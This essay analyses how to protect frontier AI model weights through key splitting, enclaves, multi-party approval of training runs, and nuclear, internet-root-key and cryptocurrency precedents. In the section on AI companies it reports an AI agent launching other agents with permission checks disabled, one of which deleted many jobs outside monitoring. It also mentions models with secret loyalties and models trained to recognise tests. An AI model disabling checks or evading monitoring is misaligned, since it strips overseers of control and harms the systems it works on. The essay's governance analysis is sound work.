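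A patient thief could still steal one site's layers this year and another's next year. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025), from Pluralis, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, proposes a defence in which neighbouring sites keep changing their layers in ways that cancel out. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 20 in two steps, one at each of two sites. On Monday the sites multiply by 8 and 2.5, and on Tuesday by 10 and 2. The result is the same on both days, but a thief who combines Monday's 8 with Tuesday's 2 gets 16 times the input instead of 20. Replacing key shares on a schedule works on the same principle.

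Pluralis tested this on two small models, of about half a billion and one billion weights. A change every 30 seconds added 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. An attacker who stitched together mismatched pieces and tried to repair them by training needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch. Frontier models are far larger, so these percentages may not apply to them. An attacker who captures every site at the same moment gets pieces that fit. Any one site can also halt the model by switching off, unless another site holds a copy of its layers.

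The most thorough remedy is to compute on the shares without ever combining them. For example, a model might have a single weight, 7, with numbers again wrapping at 11. One server holds 3 and another holds 4, which add up to 7. If the input is 5, the first server calculates 15, which wraps to 4, and the second calculates 20, which wraps to 9. The results add up to 13, which wraps to 2. This matches the correct answer, 7 × 5 = 35, which also wraps to 2, and neither server has ever held the weight itself.

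Additions and multiplications by a known number are easy to do on split weights. Language models also compare numbers and raise them to powers, which requires the servers to exchange many messages. In *PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* (2023), Dong and colleagues ran a model with seven billion weights on three servers, any two of which could have pooled their shares to recover it. Each token took five minutes, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours, compared with a few seconds on an ordinary graphics chip. Researchers have since found faster methods, but a commercial service would need a speedup of several thousand times.

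| How the model runs | Measured cost | What someone gains by seizing one site |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary memory | None | A full copy |
| In an attested enclave | Under 7% on most queries | A full copy if they can break the hardware |
| With layers spread over sites | 3% more delay and 10% more memory for the changing layers, plus the delay from distance | Some of the layers, and often the power to halt the model |
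| On secret shares | About five minutes a token in 2023 | Numbers that look random, and often the power to halt the model |

Of these remedies, only enclaves seem to have low enough overhead for everyday use at full scale with today's frontier models. Spreading the layers as well would protect against a host who can break an enclave, but it would slow the model down. A government might accept that for its most dangerous model, but a company selling a chatbot probably would not.

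### What the AI companies do now

No large AI company is known to divide the key to its weights among outside organisations. Companies instead have approval rules for their own staff, and Anthropic has published the most detail. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must plug in a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, and that its systems reject commands from unapproved network locations even when the password is correct.

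The strength of such a rule depends heavily on how many people can take part. If 50 employees can request or approve access and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least two are is about 9%. With ten employees, it is about 0.4%. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists a cut in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. These accounts don't need approval for each use, so nobody has the chance to refuse.

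Approval rules must cover software as well as people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff learned of them only from the damage. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. The company also uses Claude to help review routine changes to the code that protects its weights, mostly in less sensitive files. This is efficient, but a model with a secret loyalty could not be trusted to help protect its own weights.

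Anthropic's more unusual measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. The limit works because the file is large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send out two terabytes in about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and hopes to make them low enough to stop even an attacker who has otherwise taken over much of its network. Since then it has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These measures do not prevent someone from physically stealing the drives.

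OpenAI described much the same pair of measures in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Several people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models, and the research network can reach only a fixed list of internet addresses.

### Who the rules are meant to stop

Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, activists, terrorists, corporate spies and what it calls basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. Sophisticated insiders, who have lasting access or can request temporary access, are out of scope. The two-person rule therefore governs the same employees whom Anthropic does not promise to stop. Until May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history. The company widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated the new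 protections.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their own data centres, and a senior executive at one of them could in principle order a team to extract the weights from a running machine. Critics have argued that Anthropic is therefore breaking its promise to protect against corporate spies, unless it counts other companies' employees as its own insiders.

Anthropic's staff replied that the scenario is outside the policy's scope, that few people at the cloud companies have authorised access to weights, and that Anthropic's protections also apply in its partners' data centres. In 2025 Anthropic required those partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm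 found no gaps in the design. The critics answered that such hardware has a long record of failing against people with physical access to it.

The critics have the stronger argument about wording. Anthropic defines insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which many data-centre employees have in some sense, although few readers would call them Anthropic's insiders. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how likely such a theft is. Even the critics think it improbable at present, because an executive who ordered it would risk prison and the company's reputation. The threat of punishment deters theft but doesn't reduce the payoff, because a successful thief would still get a full copy of the weights.

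States are harder to defend against. The research organisation RAND grades the security of weights from 1 to 5, where level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 also recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

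Anthropic's policy also recommends controls that would stop a company's own chief executive from misusing models that can automate research. A two-person rule does little to prevent this, since both people work for the chief executive. Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027. It presents these measures as recommendations for the industry and declines to promise that it will follow them if other companies do not.

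Current security is well below that. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company believes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. The same commentary notes that the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, so outsiders can't judge how complete those controls are. Anthropic also expects the motive for theft to grow, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company makes it harder to misuse Claude or to train imitations on its answers.

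Anthropic is working on two relevant projects, which it updated in October 2026. One is a set of prototype environments cut off from other networks, to find out how much isolation would slow its staff. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It now plans to run models in isolated environments soon, though it has put little of this effort into physical security and has published no figure for the lost productivity. The other project is a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the approved model for an altered one, but it would not prevent theft.

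### Nine governments and one key

The most concrete plan for dividing weights among governments is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s on which he models it. He describes the note as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

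The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, all of which would have access to kill switches. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree.

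This would probably mean giving each country one share of the key and requiring six of the nine shares for decryption. Any four countries could then block decryption by withholding their shares, because only five would remain.

| Group | Shares | Can decrypt | Can block decryption | Can win an ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| The Five Eyes | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
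| The four chip-supply countries | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| United States and any five others | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All founders except the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

The table shows that the keys and the votes distribute power differently. The United States needs five partners to open the file, but six other members could open it without the United States, even though they would lose any vote on whether to do so. American negotiators would surely notice this and could ask for a double lock, in which one key belongs to the United States and the other needs five of the remaining eight members. Opening the file would still take six countries, but the United States could block it alone.

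Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that agree not to train frontier models would share 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or setting the basic rules for its behaviour, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

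The United States might be able to meet the two-thirds vote requirement alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, or before anyone had bought any of it, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry a vote. The United States would have 52 of those, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The plan doesn't specify whether votes are counted this way. If they are, the other founders' agreement is the only real limit on the United States in major decisions, and the draft treaty at the end of the note omits the requirement for that agreement.

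Ordinary decisions could also undermine the keys. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include choosing the security software or the people who guard the machines. The United States could therefore choose both with its simple majority. Key holders who rely on attestation would have to insist on approving every change to the software themselves.

The nine governments holding shares are also not fully independent of one another. All are American allies, and several depend on American troops, so Washington could pressure five of them at once with a single threat. They might also store their shares using the same commercial products, and custodians that use the same software should count as one target.

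### What a host government could take

MacAskill intends the encryption to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once they have produced AGI. How well it would work depends on when the seizure happens.

If American forces seized the buildings while the model was not running, they would get many chips and an encrypted file. They would have one share of the key and would need five more to decrypt the AGI. They could stop half of the project's computing, but the other members could still load the model in their own half if six of them agreed.

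If the model is already running in ordinary memory, the same forces would get all of it without needing any shares or votes, along with the chips to run it. The other members could refuse to release the keys to later models, so the United States would have a snapshot that slowly went out of date. But it could keep training that snapshot with half of the project's computing power, perhaps with help from the company that built it, if that company was American. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors.

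Enclaves would make this harder, but they would hinder the United States less than almost anyone else. It would have the machines, laboratories able to take them apart, and legal power over the American companies Nvidia, Intel and AMD. The other eight members would rely on attestations from companies under the jurisdiction of the state they were guarding against. They could reduce this dependence by requiring a second signature from a chip made elsewhere, but no one has yet shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model.

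Spreading the layers across countries would protect them better. If the sites in the United States never held more than half of the layers, seizing all of those sites would yield only half the model. But conversations would be slower because every token would have to cross an ocean, and each side could halt the model by cutting the link. The United States might also be able to train the missing half. It would have the expertise, and even by Pluralis's figures for small models, a partial copy can reduce the text needed for training by up to 40% compared with starting again.

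Another part of the plan raises the payoff of seizing the model. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and MacAskill wants its training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He has good reason to want this, since a project well ahead of its competitors could slow down at dangerous moments. But whoever seized a running copy would then face no rival with an equally capable model.

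MacAskill qualifies the whole encryption scheme with "if technically feasible." Governments could encrypt a stored file and divide its key among nine capitals today. But neither enclaves nor split layers have been shown to keep a frontier model's weights from a powerful state while the model runs on that state's territory. Until they are, the other members could protect themselves better by refusing to load the full model in any country they would not trust to keep it.

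## What nuclear, internet and cryptocurrency keys show

Armed forces, internet engineers and cryptocurrency firms have divided keys among several holders for years, and some of their schemes have failed publicly.

### Two officers, five crews

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the controls that launch it. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

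Each two-officer crew also has only one vote. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*), which makes this a 2-of-5 scheme. If three whole crews refuse, the other two can still launch the missiles. To prevent a launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse.

Crews can't launch on their own initiative, because the missiles stay locked until the crews receive a code, which comes with the launch order. Without that lock, such a low threshold would be reckless. The threshold is low so that a lawful order still works after an enemy has destroyed three of the five centres.

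The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks explains that a nuclear weapon should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. Each safeguard against misuse is another thing that can fail when a lawful order arrives. A 4-of-5 rule for model weights has the same drawback, but a company that can't load its model for a day loses only money, while a country that can't retaliate may invite an attack.

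Launch officers can check that an order is authentic, but Knight-Boyle points out that they cannot know why the president gave it. Ten officers in bunkers therefore protect well against a forged order but offer almost no protection against a genuine order that is unlawful or mad.

### Locks inside the weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe but had little to stop an ally from taking one. Inspectors in Germany saw a loaded aircraft on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until officials had plans to fit them with coded locks, which became known as permissive action links.

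Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims in rising order of difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle;
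- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

The military had already partly achieved the first. Wiesner thought the last would need further work on weapons that destroy themselves when someone tries to bypass the lock. He costed five programmes, and Kennedy chose the largest, at about $23 million. It was supposed to finish in August 1964, but in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no such lock.

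Wiesner's fourth aim amounts to lowering the payoff of seizure, and later designs came close to achieving it. These designs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to cut around the lock, so whoever seized it has a device that only a weapons factory can repair.

A lock of this kind moves the valuable control point from the weapon to whoever has the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency the president could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready to use, and as dangerous, as it was before the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code at its American missile silos to eight zeros. The Air Force denies it. If Blair is right, the people who had to operate the lock had quietly put being able to launch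 when ordered ahead of preventing an unauthorized launch.

### A warhead can't be copied

A locked warhead and an encrypted file of model weights are both useless to a thief without a code that someone else holds. But a warhead is a single object, so a stolen one is missing from its bunker, and recovering it ends the threat. A thief who copies decrypted weights leaves the original in place, perhaps unnoticed, and can make many more copies before anyone starts looking.

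A warhead also stays locked until, at worst, the last few minutes of its life, so the designers of nuclear locks never had to protect something in continuous use. A model is unlocked whenever it is in use, which may be all the time and in forty data centres at once.

Finally, a warhead's lock is built into the warhead and can wreck it. Software can erase one copy of a model after a failed break-in, but not copies a thief has already moved elsewhere. Chips that run only approved models would be more like permissive action links than encryption is, because chips and warheads are physical objects that a thief can't duplicate.

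### Two governments, two keys

The Thor missile is the nearest nuclear precedent for countries sharing control of an AI system. From August 1958 the United States sent Britain 60 Thors, which 20 Royal Air Force squadrons operated while American personnel looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command, Control and Communications* dates this arrangement, known as dual-key control, from 1958 to 1963. A British officer had the key that launched the missile, and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead.

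This was a 2-of-2 scheme, so either government could block a launch and neither could make one alone. It gave Britain a guaranteed say, which it had failed to get over the American bombers on its soil. In 1950 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked President Truman for a written promise to consult Britain before using atomic weapons. Truman refused, and told Attlee only that he wished to keep him informed. According to Knight-Boyle, a formal agreement on joint decisions followed in 1958, but it made consultation depend on the "circumstances at the time". An American president in a hurry could have decided that the circumstances didn't allow it, but would have found it harder to bypass a British officer who held a launch key.

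The same difference matters for an international AI project. A member with a share of the key has more power than a member with only a right to be consulted, provided that the machinery won't work without the share. The weak point of the Thor scheme was that both keys were on the same base, where British troops outnumbered the American custodians and could presumably have taken the second key by force. The alliance protected the scheme, since by seizing the key Britain would have gained a few missiles and lost its main defender. Governments that keep their shares of a model's key at home would have better physical protection, but only until the model is running in the host's data centre.

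### Why one person can still order a launch

These pairs of keys operate below the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Wellerstein (2020) finds that in nearly every nuclear-armed state, this authority rests with the head of state alone.

The American rule of presidential authority over nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority. Three years later Truman told his defence secretary that he would not have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so the only safeguard was to keep both the bombs and the decision to use them away from the armed forces. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* still describes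 presidential authority as the way to keep the weapons under civilian control.

Speed later became the main argument. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to choose a response, and an enemy who could prevent retaliation by killing one person would have a strong reason to try. President Eisenhower therefore allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if an attack left no time to reach him. This reduced what an enemy could gain by killing the president, but it gave several generals the means to start a nuclear war. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

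From 1957 to 1968, other standing orders called for an automatic full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China was not involved. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing them. Better communications and early warning later made delegation less necessary, and the last formal case of delegation that Knight-Boyle could find ended in 1992.

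Knight-Boyle considers and rejects requiring a second signature for a nuclear launch. The usual candidate is the secretary of defence, whom the president appoints, so the check would be weak. The country would be unable to respond to an attack if the second signer disagreed, or was dead or out of reach. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief would also probably be unconstitutional.

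The point about appointment is the strongest, and it applies equally to two-person rules inside AI companies. The point about delay is much weaker when the president wants to strike first, because no missiles are incoming and there is time to ask someone else. The national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would then argue over whether the exception applied. This is a real drawback, but perhaps a tolerable one for such an important decision.

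The only check on a president's launch order now is that senior officers may ask questions and must refuse an illegal order. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour and told the military to consult him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order, but officers had no obligation to obey him over the president. Sole authority also makes the equipment around a leader a target, as when plotters took Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase in 1991.

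Very few decisions about AI must be made within ten minutes. A company can wait a week for signatures before it releases a model or moves its weights, so the best argument for sole authority, the need for speed, mostly doesn't apply. It might apply to AI systems that defend a network or direct weapons, and the people in charge of those will probably make the same argument for a single decision-maker that generals made in the 1950s.

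### Fourteen people and the internet's root key

When someone types a web address, the domain name system looks up the site's numerical address. Digital signatures let the recipient check that the answer is not forged. Each signature relies on a key that a higher key has signed, and the chain ends at the root key-signing key. Whoever controlled that key could vouch for false entries at the top of the system.

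Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit organisation ICANN, manages the root key. About four times a year, its staff use it to sign the working keys that the company Verisign uses from day to day. The root key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. The modules sit in safes inside locked rooms, and at each signing ceremony staff follow a detailed script while witnesses initial and time the steps, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

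There are two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, each with seven outside key holders called crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate the key, and none of them may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each officer uses a metal key to open a deposit box containing the credentials that switch on the module. Activation therefore requires both three officers and the staff who open the rooms and safes. BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes* explains that another seven people hold shares for rebuilding the system after a disaster, and that five of them must take part.

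The work takes little of each officer's time. A typical ceremony lasts three to four hours and an officer makes one or two trips a year, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. The organisers invite more than three officers each time in case someone misses a flight. They have been less strict about replacing officers. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists several who served from 2010 until 2023 or later, which gave anyone who wanted to bribe them more than a decade to try.

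Both of the scheme's best-known difficulties came in 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, staff in El Segundo found that they couldn't open one of the safes. Davies (2020) postponed the event in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* and noted that the Virginia site was a complete replica that could take over. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, as The Register (2020) reported, and the ceremony took place about three days late. The safe caused the delay, as every key holder had been available.

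The pandemic was more serious. In April 2020 ICANN's board warned that parts of the internet might stop working in July if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). ICANN moved the next ceremony from Virginia to California. Four key holders sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them and produced enough signatures to last nine months instead of the usual three (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*).

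The internet kept working, but for that one ceremony the staff had four keys under a rule that required three, so the outside holders became observers. Nobody seems to have abused this, and everyone knew about it in advance, which is much better than an informal exception. But an emergency plan can give one organisation the power that the threshold normally denies it. An attacker who can cause or prolong an emergency may not need to corrupt any holders. Signing for longer periods is safer, because it gives holders more time to arrive without letting anyone else use their keys.

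This ceremony would suit rare decisions about AI, such as approving a new version of a model or changing the rules that govern it, but not everyday use, since the root key is used for only a few hours a year and kept in a safe the rest of the time. ICANN can also replace the root key if someone steals it, and computers that have updated will then ignore signatures from the old key. It first replaced the key in 2018, as a planned precaution. A stolen AI model can't be cancelled in this way, because there is no way to stop all the world's chips from running it.

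### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held an election using Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. According to the association's notice, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read votes or fix the result.

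One of the three, the cryptographer Moti Yung, permanently lost his part of the key. The other two could do nothing without it, so the association annulled the election in November and started another. Yung resigned as a trustee. The new rule requires only two of the three, and the association promised a written procedure for handling keys, according to heise online's *WTF*.

Two trustees can now collude, so the association had in effect swapped one risk for another. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. Assuming, as earlier, that each holder has a 10% chance of being captured and a 5% chance of accidentally losing the key, all independent, the options compare as follows.

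| Rule | Trustees who must collude | Lost keys it can survive | Chance of capture | Chance of accidental lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 (before) | 3 | 0 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 2-of-3 (after) | 2 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The 2-of-3 rule makes lockout about 20 times less likely and capture 28 times more likely. A 3-of-5 rule would have kept the original promise that no two people could read the votes, and it has the lowest chance of lockout of the three rules, but it requires finding two more trustees and teaching them to look after a key.

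That last part is difficult. The IACR (2024) announced a paper on its website warning that using trustees in elections is harder than it might seem, partly because one of the few published methods for creating such keys was insecure. The card that identifies a US president to the nuclear command centre has also gone missing. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI found it in a bin.

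Losing a key caused the association only a month's delay and some embarrassment, because members could vote again. The owner of an encrypted model who lost the key might have to repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The owner would probably have some warning, though, and as long as one copy of the model is still running, staff can encrypt it again under a new key. A running copy makes theft easier, but it also serves as a backup. The model would be unrecoverable only if no copy was running, which is how a cautious government would keep its most dangerous model.

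### Five keys that one company could use

Players of the game Axie Infinity used the Ronin network to move cryptocurrency. Nine computers called validators, each with its own key, checked transactions on Ronin. The network's bridge, a pool of deposits linking it to other networks, released money when five validators signed. On 23 March 2022 hackers took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar, about $625 million altogether, according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*.

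Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation of the game's supporters. In November 2021 the DAO let Sky Mavis sign for it to help with a rush of users. That arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes how the attackers deceived one employee, got into the company's systems and found they could produce all five signatures from there. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state group.

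This was nominally the 5-of-9 rule whose capture risk came to about 0.09% with independent holders. But once a single company can produce five signatures, the risk is the 10% chance of breaking into that company, more than a hundred times higher. Even if someone had remembered to cancel the permission, the attackers would still have needed only one of the five outside validators, and the risk would have been about 4%.

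Two problems in this case seem likely to recur with AI. First, the key holders began with some independence and gave it up for a sensible reason, to cope with a busy month. Key holders for a model will get similar requests, because a company that needs approvals at three in the morning will ask its partners to let it approve on their behalf. Second, the number of key holders shows very little about how hard the keys are to seize. An auditor should check every few months how many organisations an attacker would have to break into to collect enough signatures.

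Sky Mavis first announced that it would require eight of nine signatures (Fortune, 2022). That makes theft harder, but it also lets any two holders freeze the money by refusing to sign, and Sky Mavis could do this alone for as long as it ran two or more validators. The company planned to have more than a hundred validators in the longer term, which would help to the extent that different people ran them. It also promised to repay users from new investment and its own funds.

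Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft, and only noticed then because a user couldn't withdraw money. Its redesigned bridge requires a person to approve very large withdrawals. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its computers is a similar precaution. It is more necessary because customers wouldn't notice if a model's weights were stolen, and because no insurer or investor could make up for the loss, as they can when money is stolen.

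### Three honest signatures on the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost more than twice as much without anyone stealing its signers' keys. It kept a large reserve in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve a transfer, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts but actually gave the thieves control of the wallet, and the thieves emptied it of $1.46 billion. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever.

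The attackers had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that all the signers used this page, so they all saw the same false description. If ten signatures had been required instead of three, ten signers would have made the same mistake. In the terms of the beta-factor model, all of the risk was shared, even though the signers themselves may have been fully independent.

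Signers can address this by checking each request on separate devices, with software from different suppliers, and refusing to sign if the descriptions differ. An attacker then has to corrupt several programs at once. Nuclear launch crews do part of this when they compare the codes in an order with a sealed card from their own safe, which doesn't depend on the network that delivered the order.

Signers of AI decisions need the same protection, but it would do less for them. Suppose five organisations must approve a new version of a model. Each can calculate the file's fingerprint on its own computer to confirm that it is the version the testers examined. This defeats an attacker who swaps the file at the last moment, as Bybit's attackers in effect swapped the transaction. But a Bybit signer who saw the true transaction could have understood it and refused, whereas nobody can read several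 terabytes of weights and see whether the model has a secret loyalty. The five organisations have to rely on the testers' report, so if they all use the same testers, someone who controls that team can obtain five genuine signatures for a model that none of the signers would knowingly have approved.

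## Requiring several parties to approve a training run

Outside parties can approve or refuse a training run before it starts. Girish Sastry and colleagues made an early case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which suggests that several parties could jointly control the computing power for the riskiest training runs. Someone who took over a company's management would then be unable to train a new model for their own purposes, and taking over one of the approving parties would give them only one vote.

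### From declaration to use

No government is known to use the full procedure described here, but the steps are simple. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations on 100,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 145 days. The developer declares these figures, the model's purpose, and the weights and data that training will start from. It also declares its safeguards: who can access the weights, which tests will take place, and what result would stop the training.

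Five named bodies review the declaration, and any three can approve it. They might be a government agency, a testing laboratory, the cloud company that hosts the chips, the developer's own safety board, and a regulator from an allied country. Each body uses its own computer to calculate a fingerprint of the declaration and the training code, then signs the fingerprint. The data centre releases the chips once it has three valid signatures on the same fingerprint, so nobody can swap in different code afterwards.

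The permit should expire quickly. If it lasts two weeks, the developer needs about ten renewals, and someone who seizes the company just after a renewal can train for at most two weeks. But frequent renewals give the signers more chances to obstruct. At $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so three signers acting together could demand a lot for their cooperation. A one-week grace period before the chips stop would weaken their bargaining position, but it would also give someone who seized the company another week of training.

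During the run, the signers need to know that the developer is doing what it declared. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by recording fingerprints of the chips' memory at random moments, a method described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). An auditor later asks for the full contents of memory at those moments, and for the code and data that lead from each snapshot to the next. An extra training stage would change the memory in ways that the declared steps can't explain. Such an audit exposes trade secrets and takes skilled engineers a lot of time, so auditors would probably check only a sample.

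The last approval comes before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model. A finished model can write code, plan or hack for its maker months before the public sees it. The signers can also test the complete model for the first time, whereas before the run they had only forecasts. It makes sense to require more signatures for this approval than for the one at the start.

### What each signer has to see

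Every signer needs enough evidence to judge the whole application, and some of that evidence has to come from outside the developer. If the signers divided the review, with the laboratory judging safety and the cloud company confirming the size of the run, each would be a single point of failure. Someone who bribed the laboratory would get a false safety report, and the other signers would approve the run in good faith.

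| Question | Evidence a signer can check | How a developer could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the run? | The cloud company's bookings and the site's power use | By running part of it elsewhere under another name |
| What does it start from? | Fingerprints of the starting weights and code, and random samples of the data | By hiding harmful material in data nobody sampled |
| Do the safeguards work? | Tests on the previous model and on unfinished versions, by testers the signer chose | By training the model to recognise tests |
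| Whom will the model obey? | The full rules for its behaviour, and a list of everyone who can change its training | By adding an undeclared stage of fine-tuning |

Evaluators who work inside the company can see much more than those who read its reports. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But METR would be a shared weakness, like Bybit's web page, if all five signers relied on it.

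### A duty in law

The easiest way to enforce approval is a law forbidding large training runs without it. Two existing laws use the number of training operations to determine which models they cover, but neither requires developers to get approval before training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

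Anthropic's chief executive proposed going further on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) says he suggests the government could have the power to block training or releases. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

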